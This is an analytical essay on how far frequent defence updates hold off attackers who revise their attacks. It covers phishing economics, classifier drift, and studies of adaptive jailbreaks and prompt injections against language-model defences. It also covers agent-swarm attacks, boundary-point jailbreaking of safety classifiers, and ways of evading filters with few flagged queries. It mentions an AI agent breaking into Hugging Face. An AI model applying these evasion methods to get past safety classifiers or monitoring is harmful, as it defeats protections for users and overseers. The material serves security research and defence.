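The 21 hours are the average from *Sunrise to Sunset*, and hour 16 is when browser warnings peaked in that study. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports that a domain name can cost as little as $1. The other numbers are invented. Assuming a steady stream of visitors overstates the benefit of the late cut-off, because real victims tend to come early. If 63% arrived in the first nine hours, the cut-off at hour 16 would save about 320 people instead of 500. A sudden cut-off for everyone is also unrealistic. In 2019, for example, about 8% of the recognised customers' visits came through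 Samsung's phone browser, which had no phishing warnings as far as the researchers knew.

Cutting off traffic after ten minutes protects more than 99% of the visitors if the attacker gives up. But if the defence recognises only the domain name, an attacker who buys a new domain every ten minutes still reaches all 2,100 people over 21 hours, using 126 domains that cost $126 in total. The attacker doesn't have to change the emails, because they can link to a redirection page that forwards visitors to the newest address. Oest and Zhang's team matched phishing emails to phishing pages, and only 4% of the matched emails linked directly to the page. Lee and colleagues watched one Instagram phishing campaign change the address behind its links nine times in 24 hours.

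Some kits automate an easier version of this. Ousat and colleagues found 140 kits that copy the whole fake site into a randomly named folder and send visitors there, so blocking one full address doesn't block the next. A browser could block the entire domain instead, but if the attacker has hacked a legitimate business's website, that would also block the business.

The outcome changes if the defence recognises the kit. The attacker then has to spend $200 to earn another $17, and the campaign is no longer worth running. In general, an attacker can afford to keep replacing a tool as long as

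*earnings per visitor × visitors per hour × hours until cut-off > cost of replacement.*

With a cut-off at hour 16, replacement would have to cost more than $1,600 to make the attack unprofitable. With a cut-off at ten minutes, it would only have to cost more than about $17. Faster updates help a great deal, but only if they detect something that is expensive to change.

AI could change this calculation by making replacement cheap. If a language model can rewrite the kit for $10 and remove everything the defence recognises, the attacker makes a profit even when every version lasts only ten minutes. The attacker would not need to learn anything from the target, because random changes would work as long as they altered the part the defence looks for. Defenders could respond by looking for something harder to replace, such as the accounts that receive the stolen money.

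### How classifiers go out of date

Classifiers can recognise a new version of malware that resembles an old one, but their scores become less reliable over time. Malware authors adopt new techniques and ordinary software changes too, and last year's training examples don't include these changes. Researchers call this concept drift, and it happens even if no attacker has studied the classifier.

For years, the usual way of testing classifiers concealed the problem. Researchers mixed malware from several years and divided it at random into training and test sets, so a model could learn from programs that appeared after the ones it had to judge. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) argued that this was one reason for the near-perfect results in the field. They re-examined three published classifiers on about 129,000 Android apps spanning three years, training only on older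 apps, testing on newer ones, and using a realistic proportion of malware. The classifiers did considerably worse than their published scores.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a malware classifier on a year of Android apps and tested it on apps from the following months. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

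Regular retraining recovers much of the loss. Chen and colleagues had their system select the new apps it would learn most from, so analysts had to label only those. Their method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of this kind. A company that retrains every month can therefore cope with drift that takes half a year to degrade its detector.

Scam detectors also do worse on attacks unlike those they were built for. Kaur and colleagues tested an older detector, designed for fraudulent shops, on several kinds of scam site. It caught 82% of the fake online shops but only 18% of the fake prize draws. Their own system scored almost as well on five kinds of scam absent from its training data as on familiar ones. They trained it on sites reported in June and early July 2026 and tested it on sites reported within the next six weeks, so the test could not show much decline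 in performance over time.

These studies measure how a whole population of attackers changes over time, and most of those attackers were not trying to evade the particular classifier being tested. An attacker who is trying to evade it can look for a version of their attack that it already misses. Retraining the classifier next month won't help it detect that version unless someone has caught and labelled it by then.

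### Attackers who need only one victim

Most of the evidence on defence by updates concerns attackers who must reach many people to make a profit. They attack so many people that somebody soon reports them, and because they reuse their tools, the report helps everyone they have not yet reached. *Sunrise to Sunset* explicitly concentrates on mass phishing and leaves out spearphishing, in which the attacker writes to a few chosen people.

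By contrast, someone who wants one particular company's files needs the tools to work only once. If the files are worth $1 million and the tools cost $10,000, the attack is profitable even if every antivirus company recognises the tools the next day. Only a defence that changed before the attack succeeded could make it unprofitable, and changing a defence during an intrusion is a separate problem that has its own dangers.

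This weakness predates AI. Nearly two-thirds of the victims in the 2018–2019 data had visited the phishing page before anyone listed it, and in October 2026 Chrome's best protection still let through more than half of new password-stealing sites on first encounter. Human criminals did this with phishing kits that were often years old, and more than a fifth of the kits that Ousat and colleagues examined didn't try to hide from scanners. Early victims were already relying on luck, or on their bank noticing the fraud in time. AI would make things worse for everyone else if it let mass attackers replace their tools as cheaply as they now replace a domain name, or if it made attacking ordinary companies one at a time profitable.

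## How much attackers gain by revising their attacks

An attacker who needs only one victim has good reason to keep changing a failed attack until it works. How much this helps depends on what the attacker learns from each failure and how good the original attack was. Researchers measure the gain by comparing static and adaptive attacks on the same defence. Most of these experiments target image classifiers and language models, because anyone can attack a model thousands of times without harming a business.

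### The record in image recognition

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. For a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than a limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score, make the most damaging changes and repeat. The altered image may look the same as the original to a person.

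Some proposed defences train the classifier on altered images, some add a second model to detect them, and others try to clean up each image first. Many did well against existing attacks but failed once somebody designed an attack specifically for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the main episodes. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that an adaptive attacker could evade all ten detection methods they examined. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven hid the information that attackers use to choose their changes but left the classifier's errors in place, and the team got around all seven. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences published since 2018.

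*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight broken defences in the 2018 paper instead of seven, and more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in total that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the designers of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had already tested them against adaptive attacks. A designer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that nobody else can.

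The attacks were published soon after the defences they broke. The 2018 attack appeared in the same year as its targets, and the 2020 attack appeared within about two years of its oldest targets. These are intervals between publications, so they don't measure how long the attackers worked.

Adversarial training has held up better. It generates fresh attacks throughout training, so the model learns from attacks on its current weaknesses rather than from an old collection. It is hard to apply to large models, makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and gives little protection against kinds of change left out of the training.

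### Twelve defences for language models

In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a language model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent does something its user never asked for. If the agent can send email or make payments, the outsider can do real damage.

In early 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues attacked eight defences against prompt injection and got past all of them, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). That October, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on a wider range of defences, twelve in all. Three add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four screen text with a separate classifier, and two run a secret test that an injected instruction would disturb.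 Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

All the new attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by its effect on the defended model, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next batch. If the score only distinguishes success from failure, almost every early attempt scores zero and the attacker is close to guessing. For their search attack, the researchers therefore had another language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10, based on how the target responded.

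They ran the loop with four kinds of attacker, choosing for each defence the ones they expected to work best:

- A gradient attack used the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to replace, much like the attacks on images.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for texts that came closer to the goal.
- A search attack asked a language model to rewrite the best earlier candidates, without any further training.
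- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions before trying again.

The automated attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against the defences that add instructions, and 96% to 100% of the time against those that train on known attacks. MetaSecAlign, one of the defences trained on known attacks, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks. Three of the four classifiers let through 90% or more of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

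Knowing the design of MELON, one of the secret tests, helped the attacker. Against one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON works, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code.

The table compares fixed and revised attacks on two models. Each figure is the share of up to 80 simulated office tasks in which the injected instruction worked. The fixed attack is a standard text from the test suite, AgentDojo. The revised attacks come from a search that could make up to 800 attempts at each task.

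| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a classifier | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
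| MELON | Checks whether the agent would act the same way without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer who used it to test a useless defence on that model would also have measured 0%. So the gap between the columns partly reflects how weak the fixed attack was. A new attack prepared carefully on another system might have done much better than the standard text, and we can't tell from the table how much of the search's success it would have matched.

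Some defences in the table still seem to help against an adaptive attacker. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard each reduced the search's success rate from 75% to just under 50%. The researchers think a larger budget would have overcome this, and they warn that results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Human participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But a scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it, and there were sometimes hundreds of participants. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them solved 75%, and the other two solved fewer than the search did.

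The twelve defences had been public for about three to twenty months. They were not a random sample, because Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any outside text. The attack was bound to fail against those systems in most of the scenarios. The results therefore apply only to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text.

### Separating learning from repetition

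Repeated attempts raise the success rate even if attackers learn nothing from them, so an experiment on learning has to compare attackers who have the same number of attempts but different information about the earlier ones.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) made this comparison in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In one, the defender decides whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes a rebuttal defending a paper that should be rejected. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles of up to fifteen rounds. The attacker could see its previous attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender started each attempt as a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones.

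After one round, attackers had won 0% to 1% of battles, depending on the defending model. After fifteen rounds, they had won 7.9% to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising. The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at the ICML conference gives slightly higher figures for fifteen rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

Some of that increase would have happened without learning. Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in the first round. If every round had independently offered the same chance, they would have won 1 − (1 − 3/945)¹⁵ of the battles by the end, or about 4.7%, but they won 11.4%. Three wins are too few to estimate that chance reliably, so the comparison is rough. The researchers ran a more direct test on three scenarios, in which every attacker had up to fifteen attempts and only half could see what had happened in earlier attempts. Attackers with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without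 it won none. Opus won 11 of those 13 battles, so some models seem to use the history much better than others.

The difference may exaggerate how much the attackers learned about the defence. An attacker without the history couldn't see its own earlier attempts either, so it may have written nearly the same thing fifteen times. Part of the advantage of having the history could come from not repeating failed ideas. To find out, researchers would need a third group of attackers that could see their own attempts but not the replies.

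Attackers also benefited when defenders could not see earlier attempts. In another comparison, an Opus attacker won 31 of 54 battles against such defenders, but only 17 of 54 against defenders that could see the earlier exchange. A company whose security staff connect a series of odd events is more like the second kind of defender.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses a simulation that is closer to a real intrusion. It imitates a large technology company with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day. Software combines suspicious events into alerts, and a language model decides whether to close each alert or send it to a human analyst. The attacker can write some of the text the model reads, such as the stated reason for an action, and uses it to make the activity look routine. The attacker learns only the model's verdict and then tries again.

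A small model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, wrongly closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks before the attacker had written anything. Of the remaining 27, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Canale then added a fixed policy that let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's calculated risk was below 0.9. This reduced the share closed within eight attempts from 56% to 30%.

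Repetition, rather than learning, could explain the rise from 22% to 56%. If every attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 86% of the time (1 − 0.78⁸). The actual figure was much lower, presumably because some attacks were easy to disguise and others almost impossible. An attacker who sent eight different explanations without looking at the verdicts might have done just as well, but Canale's main results don't include that comparison.

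The attacker was less successful against a stronger model. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the eligible attacks after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share. Canale also tested a complete system that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and used Gemini 4 to judge the rest. With four rounds of feedback, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it tried to hide. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks had set off other alerts that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to estimate a rate. In later simulations without an adaptive attacker, the same system missed four attacks because of the model's own mistakes.

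### AI systems that find the attacks themselves

Human experts designed the attack programs that Nasr and colleagues used. If AI systems can also design them, attackers with little expertise will be able to make attacks for particular defences. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI systems can do this for image defences. An AI agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must write a program that defeats it.

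In the March 2025 version, the best agent defeated 21% of 51 real implementations. The final version by Carlini and colleagues, later that year, reports 37% for several agents combined. The same combination defeated 87% of a set of simplified defences written as exercises, so success on the exercises is weak evidence of success on messy real code. Progress between models was also greater on the real code. Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while on the exercises the figures were 79% and 75%. Today's models are considerably more capable than either.

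*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent new attack algorithms. They start with more than thirty published methods, modify or combine them, test the results and build on those. Their best method succeeded on 80% of harmful requests against an openly available safety classifier from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against MetaSecAlign, it succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse when they started with only one published method. The agents also had full access to the internals of the target models, and a person could step in if they got stuck or found a way to cheat the scoring.

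The most recent evidence is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which reports that fixed prompt injections had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Attacks that people wrote for a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The researchers had sixteen AI agents attack together, sharing notes and a list of the best attempts. Each agent could make up to 20 attempts, for a total of 320. The agents tried to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor.

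When Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the test, attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. The full 320 attempts broke 90% of scenarios on the older Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% on three leading open models. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' usual extra protections, so these figures measure the models alone.

The experiment also paired older and newer models, which is relevant to whether defences that improve between releases can keep up. The table gives the share of scenarios broken within 150 attempts, calculated from the resistance rates that Kurakin and colleagues report.

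| Defender | Attacked by the same model | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 13% |

When attacker and defender used the same model, defence improved at least as much as attack between the oldest model and the newest, which supports the hopeful view. But a model that stays in service after a better attacker appears becomes much easier to break. Gemini 3.8 Flash's attacks on itself succeeded in 27% of scenarios, while Argon's attacks on it succeeded in 66%. The three older models did not break Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. Access to the newest model therefore helped attackers more than being able to keep revising attacks with an old one.

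An AI attacker that keeps trying can also defeat a defence that looks strong at first. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that never leaked a secret was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it.

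### How far the results apply to an intrusion

The amount of feedback is one of the biggest differences between these experiments and a real attack. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the classifiers, their search had access to each classifier's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email gets far less feedback. Ma and colleagues imitated this situation with an attacker that could count its successes, as a thief can count the payments that arrive, but learned nothing else about the target. The attacker had only six rounds of revision.

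With this limited feedback, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% for a fixed attack to 28% on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the models, tasks and number of attempts all differed, so feedback explains only part of the gap. Kurakin and colleagues changed only the feedback, by letting a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker read the defender's private reasoning. This raised its success rate from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself, and from 0% to 8% against Argon.

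Even with poor feedback, revision helped more when the user's request was vague. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify an action, such as changing an address, with requests that leave the action to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the revised attack succeeded in 17% of cases with specific requests and 54% with vague ones. An injected task on a to-do list looks like the other tasks on it, so a classifier has little to detect. Someone attacking a company that gives its agents broad instructions may therefore need little feedback.

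Attackers can also retry much more freely in the laboratory. A scenario counts as broken after one success, however many failures came before it. In one contest challenge, against MELON and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of the submissions worked. An attacker with that success rate would need about 250 attempts on average, and none of the attackers described above faced a lockout.

Time is harder to judge, because a team that spends weeks finding a way through a defence has not broken it within one engagement. Those weeks may still be useful if the attacker can rehearse on a copy and bring the finished attack to the target. Jain and colleagues tested this by resending the messages from 62 successful attacks unchanged. The messages succeeded in 67% of trials against the same model but only 12% against the other two. A rehearsed attack is therefore quite reliable if the attacker knows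 which model the target uses and can get access to it. Otherwise the attacker will usually have to revise the attack on the real target, where failures may be visible.

Revision can be quick. Battles in *Adaptive Adversaries* lasted less than seven minutes on average, including all rounds. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated attacker, with no human expert, needed days to find ways to get harmful answers from two leading models. Seven minutes is shorter than almost any release cycle, and several days would be fast enough for an attacker who can rehearse.

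Attackers can gain as much by learning from one target to the next as by learning within an engagement. Kurakin and colleagues had Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash without a list of known strategies, and it broke 65% of the scenarios within 150 attempts. When it could add each successful strategy to a shared list and use the list in later scenarios, it broke 95%. Defenders have always faced attackers who learn between engagements, but an AI attacker can pass on a new method as soon as it works.

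Finally, most of these experiments end when a model produces the wrong label or takes the wrong action. An intruder in a company's network needs a series of such successes and may set off an alarm at any step, as the attacker in Canale's full simulation did. The results apply most directly to defences that are themselves classifiers or language models, such as malware detectors, phishing filters and AI systems that sort alerts. An email or program can be written in so many ways that a persistent attacker can often find one the model misjudges.

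## How many attempts learning takes, and what failed attempts reveal

A persistent attacker learns from failed attempts, but each one also gives the defender a chance to notice. To succeed, the attacker must learn how to get through before the defender has seen enough to stop the attack.

### Evading a simple spam filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to get past a classifier without knowing how it works. In each query, the attacker submits an input and sees the label the classifier gives it. They studied linear classifiers, which many spam filters used. Such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

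The attacker starts with a message that gets through and changes it word by word towards the spam it wants to send, keeping each step that the filter still accepts. When no single step works, it looks for two remaining differences from that spam that it can replace with one. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice the smallest possible number of differences, and that the number of queries grows only as a power of the number of words. Trying every combination of 100 words would take 2¹⁰⁰ queries, or about 10³⁰.

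The attacker can do this without fully understanding the filter. Lowd and Meek showed that even working out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict may be impractically hard. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extended their results to a wider family of classifiers, and the attacker still doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary between the two labels. Modern neural networks generally fall outside that family, so the guarantees don't cover them.

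Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on which words the attacker could use, and the slowest took about 6.5 million. The median successful message differed from the original spam by only 10 to 34 words. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. But Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected an attacker who knew more about spam to need far fewer queries.

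They also left open whether knowledge of today's filter would help against one that engineers often retrain. At one message a second, 9,000 queries take two and a half hours and 261,000 take three days. Many release cycles are longer than that, so an attacker could finish before the next release, as long as nobody noticed thousands of almost identical emails.

### Why a score teaches more than a verdict

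A spam filter gives the attacker a one-bit answer, since the message either arrives or doesn't. A score is more useful to the attacker. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a small change lowers a message's score from 0.97 to 0.95. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, while one who sees the verdicts learns only that the filter blocked both versions.

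*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports how the number of queries needed to fool an image classifier depends on how much of its output the attacker can see. The attacker had to make the classifier mistake each picture for a particular wrong object. The median number of queries was 11,550 when the attacker saw the scores for every kind of object, 49,624 when it saw only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million when it saw only the label. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one commercial image service charged, the median attack would cost about $28 with all the scores and about $6,500 with the label alone.

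The increase is so large because an attacker without scores has to estimate them. Ilyas and colleagues' attack added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the image kept the desired label. Estimating a proportion near one half with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 yes-or-no answers, and the attacker needs a new estimate for each change it considers.

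Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general formula for the number of queries:

*N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I*

Here ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, and I is the average number of bits each response reveals about what the attacker wants to know. For a 1% chance of failure, the attacker needs about 6.6 bits, which takes about 66 queries at 0.1 bits each, or 660 at 0.01 bits. The formula is a useful rule of thumb, but it is not always the strict minimum that Kaneko and Baldwin present it as, because one perfectly reliable answer settles a yes-or-no question however small ε is.

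The number of bits also depends on how predictable the answer is. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. A strong defence is therefore hard to learn from. If it blocks 99% of attempts, the attacker can usually guess the answer, so each attempt reveals at most 0.08 bits on average.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven language models, with tasks such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to reveal its hidden instructions. Adaptive attackers needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred if they also saw the probabilities the model gave to possible words, and a few dozen if they saw its reasoning. Doubling the information in each response roughly halved the number of queries. Attackers who only paraphrased a fixed request needed far more queries, and extra information made little consistent difference because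 they didn't use it.

### The chance of success before lockout

Whether a thousand queries is a lot depends on how many failures the defender will tolerate. A simple model combines the two. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. After each failure, the defender locks the attacker out with probability d, and otherwise the attacker tries again from the same position. If P is the attacker's overall chance of success, then

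*P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P*

because the attacker either succeeds now, or fails, survives and faces the same chance again. Solving for P gives

*P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).*

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time. If the defender locks out only one failure in a thousand, it succeeds about 91% of the time. When p and d are both small, P is close to p / (p + d), so it depends mainly on the ratio of p to d. The formula doesn't include time, so an attacker that works ten times faster gains nothing in this model, although in practice it can gain a lot if the defender takes half an hour to react.

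If the attacker learns, its chance of success, p, rises with each attempt. It might be 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and so on.

| Chance that a failure leads to lockout (d) | Success without learning | Success with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 99% |

Learning makes the most difference in the middle of the table. If half of all failures lead to lockout, the engagement usually ends before the attacker has learned much, and if only one in a thousand does, even an attacker who learns nothing will probably get in. At d = 0.1, learning quadruples the attacker's chance of getting in. To bring that chance back down to 9%, the defender would have to raise d to about 0.3, which means acting on three times as many failures and probably locking out more innocent people.

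All these values of p and d are invented, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent. That assumption often fails. For instance, some targets may have no way in at all, and neither repetition nor learning helps against those. Suppose that one target in ten gives the attacker a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine give none. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but at d = 0.001 the attacker succeeds against only about 10% of targets, compared with the 91% that the formula predicts.

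The value of d also usually rises during an engagement, because one refused login looks like a typing error but twenty in a row look suspicious. Some systems instead allow a fixed number of failures. A limit of exactly ten attempts would give the attacker who learns a 43% chance of success, slightly more than the 37% in the table, because it can count on having enough attempts to improve.

The defender does not fully control d, because an attacker can choose quiet probes, such as opening a folder that every employee may read. In July 2026, the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions that achieved nothing and still got in, so the chance that any one of them would end the intrusion must have been tiny.

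### Making fewer flagged probes

For years, researchers judged attacks on image classifiers by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a classifier whose job is security. A social media user can upload hundreds of holiday photos without consequences, but a few uploads that the filter flags as pornographic may get the account suspended. They therefore count the two separately:

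*cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag.*

By that measure, existing attacks performed poorly. At least half of their queries were flagged, and in one attack 84% were. Even the method that needed the fewest queries, a median of 328 to cause a misclassification of any kind, had 244 of them flagged.

Much of the waste came from one step, the search for the point between a blocked image and an accepted, altered version of it where the filter's verdict changes. With 10,000 possible positions, testing the middle and repeatedly halving the interval takes about 13 queries, of which the filter flags about half. Starting from the accepted image and moving one position at a time can take thousands of queries, but the filter flags only the last. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which you can drop an egg without breaking it when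 you have only one egg. A broken egg represents a flagged query. With two eggs, you can go up 100 floors at a time until the first breaks, then one floor at a time from the last safe floor, for at most about 200 drops.

Finding the right position out of 10,000 yields about 13 bits of information. An attacker who halves the search interval with each query gets about two bits per flagged query, while one who moves one position at a time gets all 13 bits from a single flagged query.

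The redesigned attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Most needed more queries in total, from about twice as many to more than a thousand times as many, although one version slightly reduced both counts. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the best redesigned attack needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. If the detector had enforced that rule, the attacker would have needed about 12 accounts instead of 25.

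Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. X, for example, allows 2,400 posts a day and, they estimate, suspends an account after five to ten violations. One of the redesigned attacks makes around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. To make that many queries, an attacker who opened a new account at each limit would need about 10 accounts because of the violation limit and about 400 because of the post limit.

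*A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* describes an attack that chooses its steps according to how much more a flagged query costs than an unflagged one. If a flagged query costs nine times as much, the attacker tests a point one-tenth of the way from the accepted image towards the blocked one. If both cost the same, the attacker tests the midpoint. The version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 reports a lower total cost than earlier methods, and changes to the image that were up to 40% smaller in some settings.

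So a defender can both punish flagged probes and limit the total number, and an attacker who avoids one of these constraints will often run into the other. The specific search methods don't carry over well to a company's network, where an intruder usually can't move from a blocked action to a permitted one in small steps, just as they can't try half a password. But an intruder can learn a lot from actions that look like ordinary work before trying anything that might set off an alarm.

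### Hundreds of thousands of queries for a few hundred dollars

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an automated attack on the classifiers that two AI companies use to stop their chatbots from giving dangerous information. After each query, the attacker learned only whether the classifier had flagged it. Defeating the classifiers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took about 660,000 queries and $330. Defeating OpenAI's classifier for questions to GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries and $210.

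A much simpler classifier that the researchers set up themselves took 25,000 to 30,000 queries to break. The companies' classifiers took more than twenty times as many, but at a fraction of a cent per query, the attack still cost less than many phones.

The price leaves out the replacement of banned accounts, which would probably have been a criminal's largest expense. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans. According to UK AISI's summary of the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. The researchers report that the attack caused many flags but don't give a number. If the classifier had flagged only 1% of the 660,000 queries and each account had survived ten flags, the attacker would still have gone through 660 accounts. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed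 several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. That work only has to be done once, whereas the attacker has to replace banned accounts every time.

People would struggle to make 660,000 attempts. Anthropic reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on a newer version of its classifiers in more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked across many different questions. At that pace, 660,000 attempts would take about 5,700 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Automation makes that many attempts practical, but they still leave a record.

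AISI concluded that improving the classifiers might not be enough, because a defence that judges each interaction separately can miss what the attacker is doing over thousands of them. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic as well. Both companies have introduced countermeasures against this particular attack. But nobody ran the original attack with bans in force, so the experiment doesn't show how soon such monitoring would have stopped it.

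### How attackers avoid the cost of failure

An attacker who is locked out of one account can continue with another. If each account gives an independent 9% chance of success, as in the model without learning, ten accounts give a 62% chance and twenty-five give 91%. The real figures could be higher, because what the attacker learns with one account remains useful with the next.

Attackers were already doing this by 2011, when Stein, Chen and Mangla reported in *Facebook Immune System* that attackers created fake accounts in parallel to get around Facebook's limits on each account. Attackers also stole real accounts, which were more valuable because people trusted them, and used those more carefully. Breaking into a company's network is more like using stolen accounts. An intruder can't simply sign up for another employee's login, so losing one may be a much bigger setback than losing a free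 email account.

An attacker who rehearses elsewhere avoids having probes flagged on the target. Lowd and Meek, for instance, assumed that their spammer would send test messages to an account protected by the same filter. In the model, rehearsal raises p before the first real attempt. When Jain and colleagues repeated their successful attacks on the same language model, the attacks worked in 67% of trials. An attacker with that chance on the first attempt would beat most defenders, even if every failure locked the attacker out immediately.

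The rehearsal is only as good as the copy of the target's defences, and a company's own alert rules, access permissions and security staff are harder to reproduce than its antivirus product. If detection happens on the antivirus company's servers, an online test machine may also reveal the new malware to that company, although the company still has to recognise it among files from millions of customers. Disconnecting the machine avoids this risk, but the test then covers only the weaker offline protection.

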